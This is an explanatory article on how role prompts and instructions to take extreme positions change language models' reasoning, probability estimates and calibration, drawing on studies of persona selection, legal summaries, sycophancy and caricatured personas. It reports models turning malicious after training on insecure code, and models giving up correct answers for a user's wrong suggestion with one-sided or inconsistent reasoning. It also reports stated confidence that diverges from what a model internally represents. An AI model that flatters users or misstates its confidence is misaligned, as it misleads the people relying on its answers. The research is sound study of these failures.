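# How role prompts and "be extreme" instructions change a language model's reasoning and calibration

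## What a role prompt asks for, and what calibration measures

A role prompt is an instruction for a language model to answer as a given character, professional or advocate. People use role prompts to get expert-sounding advice, simulate survey respondents, rehearse an opponent's arguments, or get a less bland reply. The instruction changes the wording of the answer, which is usually what the user wants, but it often changes the numbers too.

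Suppose we ask a model how likely it is that a mid-sized city will see at least a third more bus journeys within two years of abolishing bus fares. With no assigned role, the model answers 40%. Told "You are a cautious transport economist", it answers 30%. Told "You are a campaigner for free buses, take the most extreme position you can", it answers 90%. (All three figures are invented.) The 40% is the default estimate, and the other two are role-conditioned estimates. The shift from default is 10 percentage points down for the economist and 50 up for the campaigner. These numbers can't establish whether the campaigner prompt made the model a worse forecaster, partly because it isn't clear that the prompt was a request for a forecast.

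### How a role prompt works

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains role-play using this mechanism alone. If the text describes a character and then poses a question, the most plausible continuation, based on the human writing in the training data, is the kind of reply that someone fitting the description would give.

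On their account, the model does not settle on one fully specified character at the start. They compare it to a chatbot that "thinks of" an object in a game of twenty questions. If the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. A one-line role prompt also leaves many characters possible. "Campaigner for free buses" fits both a retired planner with a spreadsheet and a man with a megaphone, and adding "be extreme" makes the second more likely.

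That account mainly concerned base models, which have learned only to predict text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a newsletter article, shows how awkward these are to use. Given "What's the capital of France?", a base model might continue with a list of similar questions. If the prompt instead presents the question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model writes the assistant's reply. Developers then use a later stage of training, called post-training, to make a helpful assistant the model's default character. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on example conversations that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank replies and used the rankings to reward better ones. A model given "no role" therefore still has the role it learned in training. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, even "Paris" is an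 answer in character, because a knowledgeable assistant would give it.

Some assigned roles are much closer to that default than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave 275 roles to three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and recorded the models' internal activations as they answered. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Given a role near that end, the models typically took on the job while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. "Zealot", by contrast, was among the roles least similar to the default in both Gemma and Llama. This suggests that the cautious economist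 is roughly the usual assistant with some economics vocabulary, and that the extreme campaigner is a bigger departure. But the study measured character, not probability estimates, so the distance between two roles doesn't show how much their estimates would differ.

### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, develops this picture into a hypothesis about trained chatbots. It holds roughly that training on text teaches the model a distribution over characters, or personas, and that post-training then works like an update on evidence. When a training example pairs a request with a reply, guesses about the Assistant that predicted the reply gain weight, and guesses that predicted something else lose it. The result is still a distribution, so context supplied during a conversation can keep shifting which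 version of the Assistant appears. One can predict the chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. On this hypothesis, a role prompt is one more piece of context that shifts the distribution.

Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips vulnerabilities into a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. A LessWrong commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the hypothesis would have explained a model that stayed friendly just as well, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. A reply defending the post said the training examples looked egregious rather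 than careless. It also cited a model that, after training on archaic bird names, answered as if it were the 19th century, even claiming that the United States had 38 states. The commenter conceded that this was difficult to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance.

A later paper, *Story Imprinting* (2026), trained models only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, but the characters' traits could still transfer to it. This slightly supports the idea that a model represents the Assistant and the people in stories with overlapping machinery.

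In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic is confident that the hypothesis explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether it is the whole explanation and whether it will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training. In an experiment especially relevant to estimates, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a task the Assistant prefers (a dice problem) and one it strongly disprefers (planning to poison a city's water). The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically put the odds near even. So the Assistant's preferences can affect a probability even when the model is writing as someone else, and they might similarly affect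 an estimate made under a role prompt.

### Two readings of a number given in role

A number given in role can be an estimate of what the character would say or of how likely the event is. This distinction matters most for everything else here, and it holds whether or not the persona account is right. If real free-bus campaigners were asked the bus question and mostly answered around 90%, the model's 90% would be a correct estimate of what a campaigner would say, even if the buses stayed empty. Checking the 90% as a probability requires a record of what happened in cities that abolished fares.

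Some prompts clearly ask for the answer the character would give. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025) simulated travellers in Toulouse and told the model to make mistakes and forget things as a person would. Where the character was unlikely to know something, the instruction was "you must pretend you don't know it either", so a correct answer could be a failure. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) similarly had models play people of different ages in a game of choosing repeatedly between two uncertain payoffs, where a simulated child was not meant to play like an adult. The models could reproduce the way human exploration changes with age.

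A prompt that asks for a prediction instead of role-play can still be asking for a particular person's answer. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) simulated respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, a cross-national opinion survey. One prompt told the model to immerse itself in the respondent's persona. Another dropped the role-play and told the model to predict the response that this individual would most likely give. Both prompts asked for the respondent's answer, so both could be scored against what the real respondent had chosen. Under every wording tested, a fuller profile of the respondent improved accuracy, with diminishing gains.

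*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) scores both correctness and fidelity to the persona on the same tasks. Its "expertise advantage" is the share of questions a model answers correctly as an expert minus the share it answers correctly with no persona. Its "fidelity" score ranks personas by how well they should do, for instance from uneducated to graduate-level, and computes the rank correlation with how well they actually did, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. If the model gets more mathematics wrong as an uneducated person, fidelity goes up and correctness goes down, so no single score can reward both.

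Plenty of everyday prompts don't settle which answer the user wants. With the cautious economist the ambiguity looks harmless, since most people who ask for an economist want the economist's accuracy. Even there the readings can separate: if real transport economists are overconfident about fare policy, a faithful imitation will be overconfident too. With the campaigner they separate at once. "Take the most extreme position you can" is most naturally a request for advocacy, and on that reading 90% is not a forecasting error. It becomes one when somebody copies it into a budget as the probability that ridership will rise. (Whether a false statement made in role is a lie is a different question again.)

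### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration applies only to the second reading. It is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. In the example from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), if one collects all the cases to which a model assigned a probability of 0.3, about 30% of them should turn out to be so. For claims that are either true or false, with stated probability p̂ and outcome Y (1 if true, 0 if false), the condition is

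$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of estimates. If one city abolishes fares and ridership jumps, that result alone doesn't show whether 40% or 90% was the calibrated probability of a jump. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that perfect calibration is impossible in any practical setting, so researchers measure how far a model is from it.

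The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by stated confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin B<sub>m</sub>, acc is the fraction of answers that were correct and conf is the average stated confidence. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

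The Brier score skips the binning. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p<sub>i</sub> and its outcome o<sub>i</sub>, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

In an invented example, a model makes ten claims, gives each a 70% probability, and seven turn out true. The seven true claims contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the three false ones 0.7² = 0.49 each, so the Brier score is (0.63 + 1.47)/10 = 0.21. If a role prompt leaves the claims unchanged but raises the confidence on each to 95%, the true claims contribute 0.0025 each and the false ones 0.9025 each, and the score worsens to 0.2725. The third row of the table adds a forecaster who gives 100% to the seven true claims and 0% to the three false ones.

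| Stated probabilities | Claims judged correctly | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| 100% on the seven true, 0% on the three false | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same in the first two rows, so reporting accuracy alone would hide the change. The difference in Brier score, 0.0625, is exactly the square of the 25-point calibration gap. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving every claim the same probability when some were true and others weren't. For this reason, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes the Brier score for not measuring calibration alone. ECE has the opposite weakness, since the first and third forecasters both score a perfect zero even though only the third can tell a true claim from a false one.

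ECE can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of claims about buses and trams and gives each claim 75%. If all the bus claims and half the tram claims are true, 75% of the claims are true overall and the ECE is zero. Real studies also need far more than ten claims, because a forecaster whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time in the long run would see exactly seven out of ten come true only about 27% of the time.

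One can calculate ECE the same way whatever the prompt asked for. But if the prompt asked for the campaigner's opinion, the result describes how good a forecaster the campaigner is, so a model that accurately portrays an overconfident person should score badly.

### The default as a point of comparison

The shift from default measures how far a role moves the model's answer, and that move can make the answer more accurate. If ridership rose by a third in 60% of the cities that abolished fares, the economist's 30% would be further from that frequency than the default 40%, while a milder campaigner's 55% would be closer than either. The model's default estimates can be biased, as its default confidence certainly can.

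*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. The post-trained models in their normal chat format got about 5 percentage points more questions right than the base models, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, averaging about 0.22 against about 0.06. Post-training accounted for most of the increase, and the chat format added a little. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

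The same researchers then showed each model a question and an answer, presented either as the assistant's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they elicited it, when the identical answer appeared as the assistant's. Neither condition assigned the model a role, so its default confidence already depends partly on who appears to be speaking. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's activations held well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right, but the confidence it wrote out followed a separate, almost unrelated direction.

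## How an assigned side narrows the evidence a model gives

In the bus example, the model could give the campaigner's 90% simply because extreme campaigners give high numbers. But a model usually writes an argument first, and that can also affect the number. The prompt includes the conclusion that free buses work, so the model writes points that support it: fares put off poorer passengers, ticket machines slow down boarding, and ridership jumped somewhere that tried free buses. When the model then gives a probability, it is continuing a text that contains the role prompt and three reasons to expect more passengers, and a high number fits that text best.

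Omission alone can produce a large shift. Take an invented claim that starts at even odds, where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Three arguments for the claim each double the odds and three arguments against it each halve them. With all six,

$$1 \times 2^3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 1,$$

which is 50%. With only the three in favour, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. That is a shift of 39 percentage points (about 2.1 in log-odds), even though every argument is true and has its proper weight. Admitting one of the contrary arguments brings the figure down to 80%, and admitting two brings it to 67%. A campaigner may also exaggerate each argument, which would add to the shift. On the other hand, multiplying the factors assumes that the arguments are independent. Three descriptions of the same bus trial shouldn't count as three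 doublings.

A careful reader who knew that the list came from an advocate would keep the odds at 1 to 1 instead of ending up at 89%, if a competent advocate can always find three decent points whether or not the claim is true. A model has the role prompt in its context and could apply the same discount. It therefore takes experiments to establish whether an assigned side narrows the evidence, and whether narrower evidence changes the answer.

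### Legal summaries written for one side

Court judgments are convenient for testing this narrowing because they already contain material that helps each party. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) used 200 randomly selected decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarized every decision four times, in German. For criminal cases, they wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence attorney and with no role. For private law cases, they wrote as a judge, as the plaintiff's attorney, as the respondent's attorney and with no role. The researchers could compare the resulting 1,600 summaries with expert summaries from Swissblawg, a law blog.

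The first measure was a rough bias score from 0 (no bias) to 10 (high bias). Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, assigned it after comparing o1's summaries with the blog's and listing the legal points that were missing. Summaries written as a judge averaged about 6.5. The prosecutor's scored 0.15 higher, and those of the three kinds of attorney scored between 0.48 and 0.57 higher. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the 6.5 that a supposedly impartial judge received. The score counts omissions whichever party they hurt, so a short, fair summary can still be rated as biased. The grader's prompt also described o1's summary as tailored to support the assigned role, which may well have led it to find more bias.

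For the main analysis, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 extracted the facts and the pieces of legal reasoning from the judgments and labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defendant in criminal cases or the plaintiff in private ones. They then checked which items appeared in each summary. Attorney summaries included fewer of the facts than judge or no-role summaries. The roles had no consistent ranking in how much of the legal reasoning they included.

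Cho and colleagues measured the lean by subtracting the inclusion rate of unfavourable items from that of favourable items. They report this difference but not the two separate rates. The table gives the difference for the criminal cases in percentage points, so +4 means the summary included facts helpful to the defendant 4 points more often than harmful ones. Each cell lists GPT-4o first and DeepSeek second.

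| Summary written as | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |
| Swissblawg (human experts) | +1.2 / +4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 |

The facts column hardly supports Cho and colleagues' reading of these figures as a strong and consistent pattern of selection in favour of the assigned side. The defence attorney's summaries leaned towards the defendant exactly as much as the blog's did, and less than the summaries with no role. The scores also varied across the combinations of models that produced them, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 8.2 points. The legal reasoning scores fit the claim better, with about 7 points separating the defence attorney from the prosecutor in the expected direction on both measurements. (All the reasoning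 scores are negative, perhaps because the prosecution won 57% of these cases and a summary has to report why.) In the private cases, the two graders disagreed about whether the facts chosen by the plaintiff's attorney leaned towards or away from the plaintiff.

Human readers saw a much bigger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read nine summaries of each of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. The exact percentages don't mean much, because only five of the cases were criminal and the annotators agreed only moderately, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

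The length of the summaries may explain why they looked so partisan when their selection of facts was nearly neutral. In criminal cases, o1 wrote an average of 670 words as a defence attorney and 337 with no role, although attorney summaries generally contained fewer of the facts. A smaller share of the defence attorney's wording also overlapped with the judgment (0.64 against 0.81 on a string-matching measure). The extra words were probably advocacy not found in the judgment. If so, the assigned side changed the summaries mostly by adding and reframing material, and much less by leaving out facts that hurt the client.

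### How much of this is obedience

Cho and colleagues call the effect motivated reasoning, a psychologists' term for weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. But their prompt told the defence attorney to summarize the arguments that would help the client, then the facts supporting those arguments, then replies to the prosecution's likely objections. A model that does this and leaves out the rest is following instructions. The judge and the prosecutor were told to start with the facts of the case, so the prompts also partly explain why the attorney summaries contained fewer facts. The researchers didn't run a cleaner test, in which the prompt would say only "You are a defence attorney. Please summarize the judgment".

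Two comparisons within the data come closer to isolating the role. One is between the judge and prosecutor prompts, which set out the same steps and differ mainly in the sentence that gives the model its role and duty. The prosecutor's summaries leaned less towards the defendant than the judge's on all four scores in the table, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The differences are in the direction one would expect from a motivated prosecutor, but they are well within the noise.

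The prompts for the two private-law attorneys were identical except for the client. Switching the client moved the selection of facts 1.6 points towards the new client on GPT-4o's labels and 2.5 points on DeepSeek's. The selection of legal reasoning moved 0.6 points towards the new client on one set of labels and 2.4 points away on the other. Both attorneys were told to argue, so that instruction apparently changed how the summary was written far more than the choice of client changed which of the court's points it included.

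The distinction between giving a model a role and instructing it to argue a side matters for predicting what a role prompt will do without that instruction. Cho and colleagues worry, for instance, that a model which infers from past conversations that its user is a prosecutor will start slanting summaries without being told to. Their experiment can't confirm this, because their attorneys always had the instruction. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what "argue for X" does to a model's output, since the output is one-sided either way.

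They also report that the selective pattern appeared despite balancing instructions in the prompts. The judge was told to be impartial, and the prosecutor was told to pursue incriminating and exculpatory facts alike, as Swiss law requires. The attorneys' only balancing instruction was the step about counterarguments, and in the German wording the summary had to contain replies to the other side's points, not the points themselves. In the odds example, a contrary argument that appears only alongside its rebuttal may not halve the odds.

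All versions of the prompts included these sentences, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. The prosecutor role selected facts more evenly than any other role, as we would expect if the instruction worked, but the legal reasoning it selected leaned furthest against the defendant.

### One-sided arguments placed in the prompt

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested the separate question of whether giving a model one-sided evidence changes its answer. It assigned no roles. It used 30 contested questions from history, politics and religion, roughly of the form "Was this good for these people?". Each question came with three to seven arguments for one answer, each a single plain sentence, for a total of 132 arguments. Five models answered each question 50 times, and the majority response counted as the model's answer.

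The paragraph version of the prompt listed the arguments, while the dialogue version stated that the model had already agreed with each one. The table gives the percentage of the 30 questions on which the model sided with the arguments when asked directly.

| Model | Answer format | No arguments | Dialogue | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes/No | 13 | 17 | 60 |
| | Agree/Disagree | 3 | 57 | 40 |
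| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes/No | 10 | 43 | 43 |
| | Agree/Disagree | 3 | 43 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes/No | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| | Agree/Disagree | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes/No | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| | Agree/Disagree | 3 | 17 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes/No | 23 | 37 | 43 |
| | Agree/Disagree | 0 | 40 | 10 |

Agreement rose in every row, often by 30 points or more, but it exceeded 50% in only three of the twenty conditions with arguments. On most questions the models remained opposed or neutral. The question's wording could also block the effect. When the prompt stated the viewpoint and asked the model to confirm it with yes or no ("This was bad. Right?"), nearly all answers were neutral, with or without arguments.

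The dialogue version more closely resembles a role prompt, because a character that has been arguing for three paragraphs has also already stated its own agreement. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that this kind of personal statement works best when the answer is personal too ("I agree"). That holds for three of the five models. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no difference, and Mistral 7B showed a large difference in the opposite direction.

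To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions, and agreement fell. With Llama 3.3 70B and the paragraph version, arguments from another question on the same kind of topic reduced "I agree" from 47% to 3%, the same rate as with no arguments. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that sycophancy (agreeing with the user) can't explain the result. This seems too quick, because relevant arguments for one answer are also a strong hint about which answer the user wants, and irrelevant arguments are not. A model that only followed this hint would show the same drop in agreement.

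The results also fit the odds calculation only loosely. If each argument multiplied the odds, seven arguments should persuade more than three, but there was no clear trend with the number of arguments. The number varied by question, though, so differences in topic difficulty could have hidden a trend. Because the models answered only yes or no, the experiment doesn't show how far a probability estimate would have moved from its default.

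### Whether the reasoning comes before the answer

Those arguments came from outside the model. A model in a role writes its own, and the role might determine the answer before the model writes any arguments for it. Making the model write the other side's arguments should reduce the shift if the written arguments cause it. But if they only justify an answer already chosen, a fuller list of considerations might make that answer look better supported without changing it.

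The closest evidence comes from work on sycophancy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. Each model answered the neutral question, then answered it again with a suggestion attached, either from the user ("I think the answer is B, but I'm curious what you think") or from a Stanford professor. The suggested option always differed from the model's neutral answer, and it was always wrong where a correct answer existed. The model either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

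Writing out the reasoning made a large difference to the answers, which suggests that it was not just decoration. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned a correct answer for the professor's wrong one 84% of the time when it answered immediately and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. On the questions with correct answers, reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models under both kinds of suggestion. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. With reasoning, the rate at which it gave up correct answers rose from 8% to 17% for the user's suggestion and from 16% to 25% for the professor's.

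The improvement is partly overstated because a model counts as having resisted even if it switches to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a third option in 4 to 5% of cases when answering immediately and in 31 to 37% when reasoning.

Feng and colleagues also counted how often a model that ended on the suggested option after reasoning had chosen it without reasoning too, which is more direct evidence of whether the answer came before the reasoning. On questions with correct answers where the user suggested an option, Qwen2.5 ended on that option 117 times after reasoning, and in 91 of those cases it had also chosen it without reasoning. It was therefore mostly defending an answer it already favoured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended on the suggested option 272 times and had chosen it without reasoning in only 113 of those cases. On questions without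 a correct answer, Claude ended on the suggested option 649 times and had chosen it without reasoning in only 34. Nearly all of its sycophancy on those questions appeared only when it reasoned, so the answer can't have been fixed beforehand in the same way. Whether reasoning leads to the suggested answer or defends one already favoured seems to depend on the model.

The researchers also tracked which answer three open-weight models favoured internally as they reasoned. They cut each reasoning text into ten parts, stopped the model at each cut and appended the opening words of a final answer. They then used a tuned lens, a small trained translator from a model's intermediate activations to next-token predictions, to see whether the model's original option or the suggested one was ahead. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the models already favoured it before writing any reasoning. Where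 a model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, this preference grew stronger as the text went on. This looks like a mixture of the two accounts, in which the model favours an answer from the start and its own writing then strengthens that preference.

Feng and colleagues conclude more broadly that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. Part of their evidence is weak because they sorted the cases by final answer. One group consists of cases where the model rejected the suggestion immediately but accepted it after reasoning. In that group, the model's internal lean more or less has to start against the suggestion and end toward it, whatever happens in between.

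They also classified the errors in reasoning that ends on the suggested option. Three doctoral students described the errors in 200 examples, GPT-4o condensed their descriptions into categories, and a model then labelled the remaining texts. Each column lists the most common pattern first.

| Questions with a correct answer | Questions without one |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency: the reasoning supports another answer, or none, and the conclusion jumps to the suggested one | One-sidedness: only the advantages of the suggested option, or only the drawbacks of the other |
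| Errors in calculation | Trivialized costs: the text mentions a drawback and dismisses it without a reason |
| False facts | Forced justification: weak excuses, invented fears or moral absolutes |
| A condition in the question overlooked | Inconsistency, as in the left-hand column |
| Forced reasoning: an irrelevant or twisted justification | False compromise: a middle way that wasn't among the options |

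An inconsistency between a model's reasoning and its answer is the best evidence that the answer didn't come from the reasoning. In one algebra problem, Qwen2.5 worked its way to a result of 2 and then chose the user's answer, 12.5. The researchers classify this case as a calculation error, since the algebra was also wrong. One-sided reasoning is harder to interpret. When a user suggested that a horror writer who feels guilty about enjoying his torture scenes should stop writing them, Qwen2.5 listed five considerations, nearly all of them reasons to stop. A reader can't tell whether these considerations led the model to its answer or the model chose them to support an answer it already had.

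The labels are also limited because the annotators knew that every text was sycophantic and were asked to name the failure in it. Feng and colleagues don't give matching figures for neutral prompts, so it's unclear how often these models reason one-sidedly when the prompt contains no suggestion.

These effects are hard to spot from the style of the reasoning. Length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment hardly differed between reasoning written with a suggestion and reasoning written without one. Even when the reasoning steered a model away from the suggestion, the text usually did not mention the suggestion.

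It is unclear how far these results apply to role prompts. A user who offers a guess presumably still wants the right answer, whereas a user who asks the model to play an extreme campaigner is asking for a one-sided one. The role would probably have a stronger effect than the guess, and step-by-step reasoning would probably correct less of it, because an advocate is supposed to reason toward the assigned conclusion. Feng and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

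### Motivational cues without a persona

If models were prone to motivated reasoning as people are, cues that bias people should also bias models, even when the models aren't told to argue a side. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political psychology experiments on ten models without giving them a persona. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation shifted their opinions towards their party's position. The other three experiments covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and tax cuts and an education bill.

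The models mostly failed to reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared the human and model averages across all the conditions in each experiment, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Three of the 22 model-experiment pairs with enough data showed a significant positive correlation. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy law experiment.

Another 18 pairings have no result because the model failed to answer too often in at least one condition. Claude 4.5 Haiku has no result in any of the four experiments. With the energy law, the motivational cue in the prompt affected how often three models answered at all. The models with missing results could behave differently from the rest.

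In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the arguments for and against each policy, which allows a rough check of how closely their final numbers followed the evidence. People's support for a policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments across conditions, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' correlations were lower in every case, ranging from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. The odds example assumes that a final estimate follows from the weight of the arguments, which was less reliably true of these models than of people.

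Together with the legal summaries, these results favour the view that models argue one side because they are told to. Models told to argue for a client wrote advocacy, while models given only a cue about loyalty or accuracy didn't behave like motivated people. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and very different tasks. The second result could also be explained by the fact that a reminder about party affiliation can't do much to a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues partly addressed this by giving some of the models demographic profiles in the fracking and nanotube experiment. The answers changed but still didn't match the human pattern.

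## Why extreme personas come out more extreme than real people

A demographic profile can change a model's answers without making them resemble those of the people it describes, as happened in the fracking and nanotube experiment. The model often produces a caricature by exaggerating the group's average view, understating how much its members differ, or both. Suppose 100 real free-bus campaigners answered the ridership question with an average of 75%, and most answers fell between 55% and 95%. A model that plays 100 campaigners and answers 90% every time makes both errors. If it answers 75% every time, it gets the average right, but its campaigners still agree with each other far more than real ones do.

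### What could cause the overshoot

One possible cause is that the model gives a persona the views that most distinguish its group from other people, which may not be the views most of the group holds. Suppose 80% of campaigners want more frequent buses, compared with 60% of other people, and 20% of campaigners want to ban cars from the city centre, compared with 2% of other people. More campaigners want the buses, but wanting the car ban is the better clue that someone is a campaigner, because it is ten times as common among campaigners as among other people. If the model chooses views this way, far more than 20% of the campaigners it plays will want to ban cars.

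Models may exaggerate personas because their training text probably isn't a fair sample of the people being simulated. Next-token training rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, so a model trained on a fair sample of campaigners' writing should bring up the car ban about 20% of the time. But people tend to mention their politics when they are already writing about politics, and journalists and opponents have written a lot of the text about Republicans. A prompt that begins "You are a Republican" would then resemble the texts in which being a Republican matters most. Confirming this would require tracing simulated answers back to the training text, but the experiments on political personas measure only the answers.

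A short label also leaves out how much the people who share it vary. Real Republicans have different jobs, families and grievances, which affect what they say. The model gets the same few words each time, so it may keep giving the answer of one typical Republican. Researchers have measured this uniformity but haven't settled how much comes from the short prompt and how much from post-training.

An intensity word such as "strong" or "extreme" could make the answers more extreme than the persona label alone would. The word describes the character, but a model trained to follow instructions may also treat it as a request to exaggerate. This is the least tested part of the explanation.

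### How CoMPosT scores exaggeration

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced one of the first methods for measuring caricature in simulated people. The researchers had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as various personas, such as "conservative" or "80-year-old", and collected 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote about each topic as an unspecified "person", and as each persona without being given a topic.

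A text has to pass two tests to count as a caricature. In the first, a classifier must tell the persona's texts from the unspecified person's texts on the same topic. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and its accuracy averaged over 95% in the interviews, so this test ruled out very little.

The second test measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues found the words that statistically set the persona's topicless texts apart from the unspecified person's texts on the topic, and the words that did the reverse. They converted both sets of words, in context, into numerical vectors, averaged each set, and subtracted the topic average from the persona average. This gives a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona. If s is the average cosine similarity between a group of texts and that direction (how closely the texts' vectors point the same way), then

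$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{\text{persona on topic}} - s_{\text{person on topic}}}{s_{\text{persona, no topic}} - s_{\text{person on topic}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the text reads like an unspecified person discussing the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona with no set topic. For example, if s were 0.1 for an unspecified person writing about health, 0.5 for a conservative with no set topic and 0.3 for a conservative writing about health, the score would be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

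GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity when asked to comment on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but it wrote about computers when asked to comment as a person whose identity wasn't specified. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores in the forum comments. Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature. When Cheng and colleagues made the topic of health more specific in stages, the scores fell. By analogy, a campaigner persona might be more of a caricature when asked for general thoughts on transport than when asked about ridership in a particular city.

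The score is of very limited use for judging whether personas are more extreme than real people, because it involves no real people. If actual conservatives bring up politics whenever they discuss health, a faithful imitation of them will score highly. The score also measures how much the persona crowds out the topic, so it is a poor measure of how radical the persona's opinions are. A text about nothing except the virtues of moderate conservatism could score close to 1. The score can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote comments as a woman without being given a topic, they included a happy review of a new vacuum cleaner, but the "woman" persona had one of the lower scores.

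### Political posts written from a label and from a user's history

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) later compared simulated partisans with the real people they stood for. Six models simulated 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election, replying to the same posts those users had replied to. The models were a larger and a smaller one each from Google (Gemini and Gemma), Mistral and DeepSeek. In one condition, the prompt gave only the user's political leaning and explained the scale, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In the other, it gave the user's username, bio and 30 past tweets.

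Most of the models produced a worse caricature with a user's tweets and bio than with only the user's political leaning. When DeepSeek received only the leaning of a Republican user, an automatic classifier judged about 45% of its replies to be pro-Republican. With the user's tweets and bio, the figure was 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% with only the leaning to 13% with the tweets and bio. The larger Gemini model was an exception because it wrote many partisan replies from the leaning alone.

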